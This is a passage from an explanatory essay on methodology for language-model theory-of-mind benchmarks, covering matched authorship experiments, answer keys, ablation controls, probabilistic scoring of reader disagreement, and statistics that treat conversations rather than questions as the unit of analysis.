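This is a reason to doubt that the two social tasks draw on a distinct ability in these models, but it isn't decisive, because there were only two such tasks and the sample included no closed commercial models. The models averaged 77% on false belief, and people averaged 98%.

*Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (2026) compared how nine vision-language models ranked on two theory-of-mind tasks. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.19, but nine models are too few to show whether the tasks are related.

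The format of a test also affects which models do well. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks of general capabilities and safety. For benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing a format, such as multiple choice, was a stronger predictor that two benchmarks would rank models similarly than claiming to measure the same thing (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). If the same is true of theory-of-mind benchmarks, two of them could agree mainly because both are multiple choice.

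Examining individual questions can reveal more than comparing total scores. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* uses the pattern of which models answer a question correctly to estimate which abilities that question draws on. In an analysis of 100 models and over 34,000 questions about reasoning and safety, BBQ, a test of social bias, was more closely related to general reasoning than to safety. The same method could separate theory-of-mind questions that mostly test reading comprehension from those that test something more.

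### Why existing scores can't isolate the effect of human text

GPT-4o did much better on MoMentS than on CharToM-QA, although both use human-authored material (films and novels, respectively). The gap was even larger between its scores on SimpleToM's awareness and behaviour questions, which are about the same model-written stories. Whether a model scores higher on a human-authored benchmark or a synthetic one could therefore depend on which two benchmarks are compared.

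A model's overall scores on BigToM and CharToM-QA do not show how much human authorship affects performance, because the benchmarks also differ in other ways. CharToM-QA has passages of up to 2,000 tokens instead of a few sentences, four answer options instead of two, and an answer key based on a reader's note instead of a causal template. Longer passages and disputed interpretations would probably lower a model's score, while training on *Madame Bovary* would raise it.

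### A matched experiment

A fair experiment would change only the authorship of a passage. Researchers could begin with recorded conversations whose participants said afterwards what they had been thinking. A language model would then rewrite each conversation, keeping the events, turns and approximate length.

Rewriting can change two things at once, however. Models tend to produce tidier sentences, and they also tend to state feelings that a speaker left unsaid. To separate the effects, the researchers would need four versions of each conversation. For example, a woman whose friend has just moved their dinner for the third time might say:

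| | Feeling left unsaid | Feeling stated |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker's own wording | "Right. Well. Thursday, then." | "Right. Well. Thursday, then. Bit annoyed, to be honest." |
| A model's wording | "Fine. I suppose we can make it Thursday." | "Fine. I suppose we can make it Thursday. I have to admit that I am annoyed." |

A writer who had seen only a summary of the conversation would write one question and one set of answer options for all the versions. New readers would check that the answer still held in each version, since a rewrite might remove the woman's curt tone, which is evidence for the answer. A fifth version, reworded by a person, would show whether any effect came from rewriting in general.

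The study would compare the gap between people's and models' scores under each wording. Suppose people scored 85% and models 80% with the model's wording, but people scored 82% and models 65% with the speakers' own. The gap would grow from five points to 17, which would be good evidence that natural wording makes the task harder specifically for models.

Some studies have done part of the work of comparing human-written and synthetic text about the same events. The reworded ToMi stories and ExploreToM's prose versions kept the original events, but a language model rewrote them, so both studies compare templates with model-written text. BigToM's raters compared human-written and synthetic items, but the items were about different events.

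Even the full experiment would test only the effects of wording and explicitness. It couldn't measure the effect of two friends having known each other for ten years, because the rewritten versions would keep that history.

### Who could know the answer?

Most benchmark builders won't run an experiment like this. They can still choose designs that make a score easier to interpret, but many don't. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from six leading conferences. Of these, 78% defined what they were measuring, though nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 32% included a comparison with people. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. The review lists FANToM's fictional conversations as an example of a constructed task.

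These percentages are approximate, because reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also ends in 2024, before many of the benchmarks based on books, films and private thoughts appeared.

The first choice is to name the mental state being tested. *Theory Trace Card* (2026) criticises benchmarks that test reasoning about beliefs and then present the score as evidence of theory of mind in general. Readers can check a narrower claim against the questions, such as the claim that a test measures whether a model can tell what a negotiator wants from what they have said so far. If a benchmark covers several mental states, a separate score for each is more informative than an average.

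Naming the state also makes it easier to decide who should supply the answer:

| The question | Who could know the answer |
|---|---|
| What was this negotiator told to want? | The researchers who assigned the goal |
| What was this person thinking? | That person, if asked soon enough |
| Does this character know about the letter? | Anyone who has read the whole book, if the text settles it |
| Would most people find this remark hurtful? | A group of people who answer separately |

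Benchmarks often use answer keys that don't suit their questions. NegotiationToM uses annotators' readings as the key for desires, even though researchers had already assigned those desires. CharToM-QA uses one reader's note as the key for questions on which readers may differ. People's own accounts are the best available key for what they were thinking, although they can misremember or leave things out.

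The people or programs that write the questions should be independent of the models that answer them. Otherwise the style of the answer options can affect the scores, as it may have done in DialToM. Filtering should be independent too, because discarding every question that one model gets right will make that model look worse than its rivals. Human writers avoid these problems but cost more, and a model from a company whose products aren't in the test is a reasonable compromise.

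Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks graded by a language model tended to rank models alike, even when the benchmarks claimed to measure different things. Having people grade a sample of the answers would show whether the language model was rewarding something other than understanding.

### Controls and small edits

A model should also take the test with parts missing. If it sees only the question and options, as the four small models did on MoMentS, its score measures how much it can get from the way the question is written. If it sees the book's title and the question but no passage, its score measures how much it remembers or can guess. Swapping in another person's history, as SUITE did, tests whether the right person's history matters.

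The full score means little without the score the model gets when the passage is removed. A model that gets 70% with the passage and 65% without it has hardly used the passage. One that gets 60% with it and 30% without it has probably used it a lot, though its full score is lower.

Questions about plain facts in the same passage can help show whether a model fails a theory-of-mind question because it lacks some other ability. Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers list the other abilities a task requires, such as handling a long text or following many characters, and test whether the model has them. If a model can't say who was at a dinner, its failure to say what the host believed is poor evidence about its theory of mind.

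Researchers can test whether a model understands why an answer is right by making a small edit that should change the answer. For example, in a recorded call, a man might tell his sister, "Mum's told Dad about the house." A model should say yes when asked whether their father knows about the house. Changing the line to "Mum's not told Dad about the house" should change the answer to no, while the rest of the call still sounds natural. A comparison edit, such as "Mum's told Dad all about the house", should not change the original answer. A model that gets all three versions right is probably basing its answer on whether the mother told the father.

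When altering a story, changing a word is usually safer than adding a sentence. Hu and colleagues point out that readers assume a writer mentions things for a reason. If a story about a transparent bag adds that Sam can't smell or taste what is inside, people may infer that she has to rely on the label. Some of the altered stories that models failed also contain words like "confusingly", which suggest that somebody is about to be confused. Edits to a real conversation can have similar side effects, so people should read the edited version before it is used to test models. An edited conversation is also no longer naturally occurring text, so its scores belong in a separate column.

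### Keeping disagreement in the answer key

Benchmark builders often discard questions that people disagree on, as SimpleToM did. This gives a cleaner answer key, but the discarded questions may be the ones where a model's social understanding matters most. Bean and colleagues recommend scoring methods that preserve the variation in subjective judgments.

Suppose six of ten readers think a caller sounds embarrassed and four think she sounds annoyed. An answer key based on the majority would mark "annoyed" wrong. Instead, researchers could ask each model for the probability that a reader would say "embarrassed" and compare it with each reader's answer. As in the Brier score that Cui and Lin used, the error for one reader is (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the model's probability and *y* is 1 if the reader chose "embarrassed" and 0 otherwise.

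| The model's probability for "embarrassed" | Average error over ten readers |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.40 |
| 60% | 0.24 |
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 0% | 0.60 |

A model scores best when the probability it assigns to an answer matches the share of readers who chose that answer. But it scores only slightly better than a model that always assigns 50%, so the method needs many questions to distinguish the two.

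Some disagreement comes from carelessness. Asking the same readers again a week later would help identify it, because someone who wasn't paying attention is more likely to change their answer than someone with a different interpretation. Reporting results by group may also help, since readers from different backgrounds may consistently understand a remark differently.

All this assumes the question is how the caller comes across. If the question is how she felt, and she has said she was annoyed, then the correct answer is "annoyed". The readers' accuracy, here 40%, then becomes the human baseline.

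### Comparing people and models fairly

A human baseline is only useful if people and models do the same task, and often they don't. For example, people saw each CharToM-QA question twice while the models saw it once, and NegotiationToM compared each model with a majority vote of three students.

Researchers can avoid most differences between the human and model tests by giving both groups the same text, options and instructions, and letting both look back at the passage. They should test enough people to measure how much individual scores vary. When a difference is unavoidable, such as a model's much greater reading speed, it helps to say whether it favours people or models.

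Hu and colleagues also recommend using models that stay fixed, preferably open ones. A company can update a closed model after people have sent it the test questions, and the model's score may then improve because it has learned the answers. Other researchers can also download an open model years later and repeat the comparison with a new group of people.

### Counting conversations instead of questions

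Only 16% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. For tests built from human material, the usual margin of error can be much too small because it is calculated as if every question were independent. Questions about the same conversation or book tend to be easy or hard together. A model that misidentifies the relationship between two callers may get a dozen questions wrong as a result.

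In this invented example, two models answer 50 two-option questions about each of eight conversations. The table shows the percentage each model answers correctly.

| Conversation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 72 | 68 | 64 | 56 | 52 | 48 | 40 | 60 |
| Model B | 82 | 78 | 72 | 72 | 56 | 56 | 54 | 42 | 64 |

If we treat Model A's 400 answers as independent, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 400), or 2.4 percentage points. The 95% interval is then about 55% to 65%, so the model seems to do better than guessing.

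When the conversation is the unit of analysis, Model A has eight scores, one per conversation. Their standard deviation is 13.4 points, so the standard error of their average is 13.4 / √8, or 4.7 points. With only eight conversations, the 95% interval extends 2.36 standard errors each way, from about 49% to 71%. It includes 50%, so Model A may be no better than chance on conversations of this kind.

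Adding questions about the same eight conversations would reduce the margin of error from 11 points either way to about ten at best, because the conversations differ so much. Spreading the original 400 questions over 16 conversations would reduce it to about eight.

Comparing two models on the same conversations is easier than estimating either model's score precisely. Model B's scores are higher than Model A's by 2, 6, 4, 8, 0, 4, 6 and 2 points, an average of 4. These differences vary much less than the scores do, and the 95% interval for the average difference runs from about 1.8 to 6.2 points. Model B is therefore probably better than Model A, although neither model's own score is precise.

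Some benchmarks have very few independent sources. All of Common-ToM's test questions come from one phone call, so they can't show how much a model's score would vary between calls. CharToM-QA has over a thousand questions, but they come from only 20 books. In both cases, adding a few more conversations or books would help more than adding hundreds of questions from the same sources.

Versions of a model from the same developer share training data and methods, so their results are not fully independent. If six versions of Qwen all fail a question, that is much weaker evidence that the question is hard for language models in general than if models from six different developers fail it. Hou and colleagues and Desai and colleagues therefore calculated many of their margins of error by resampling whole families of models.
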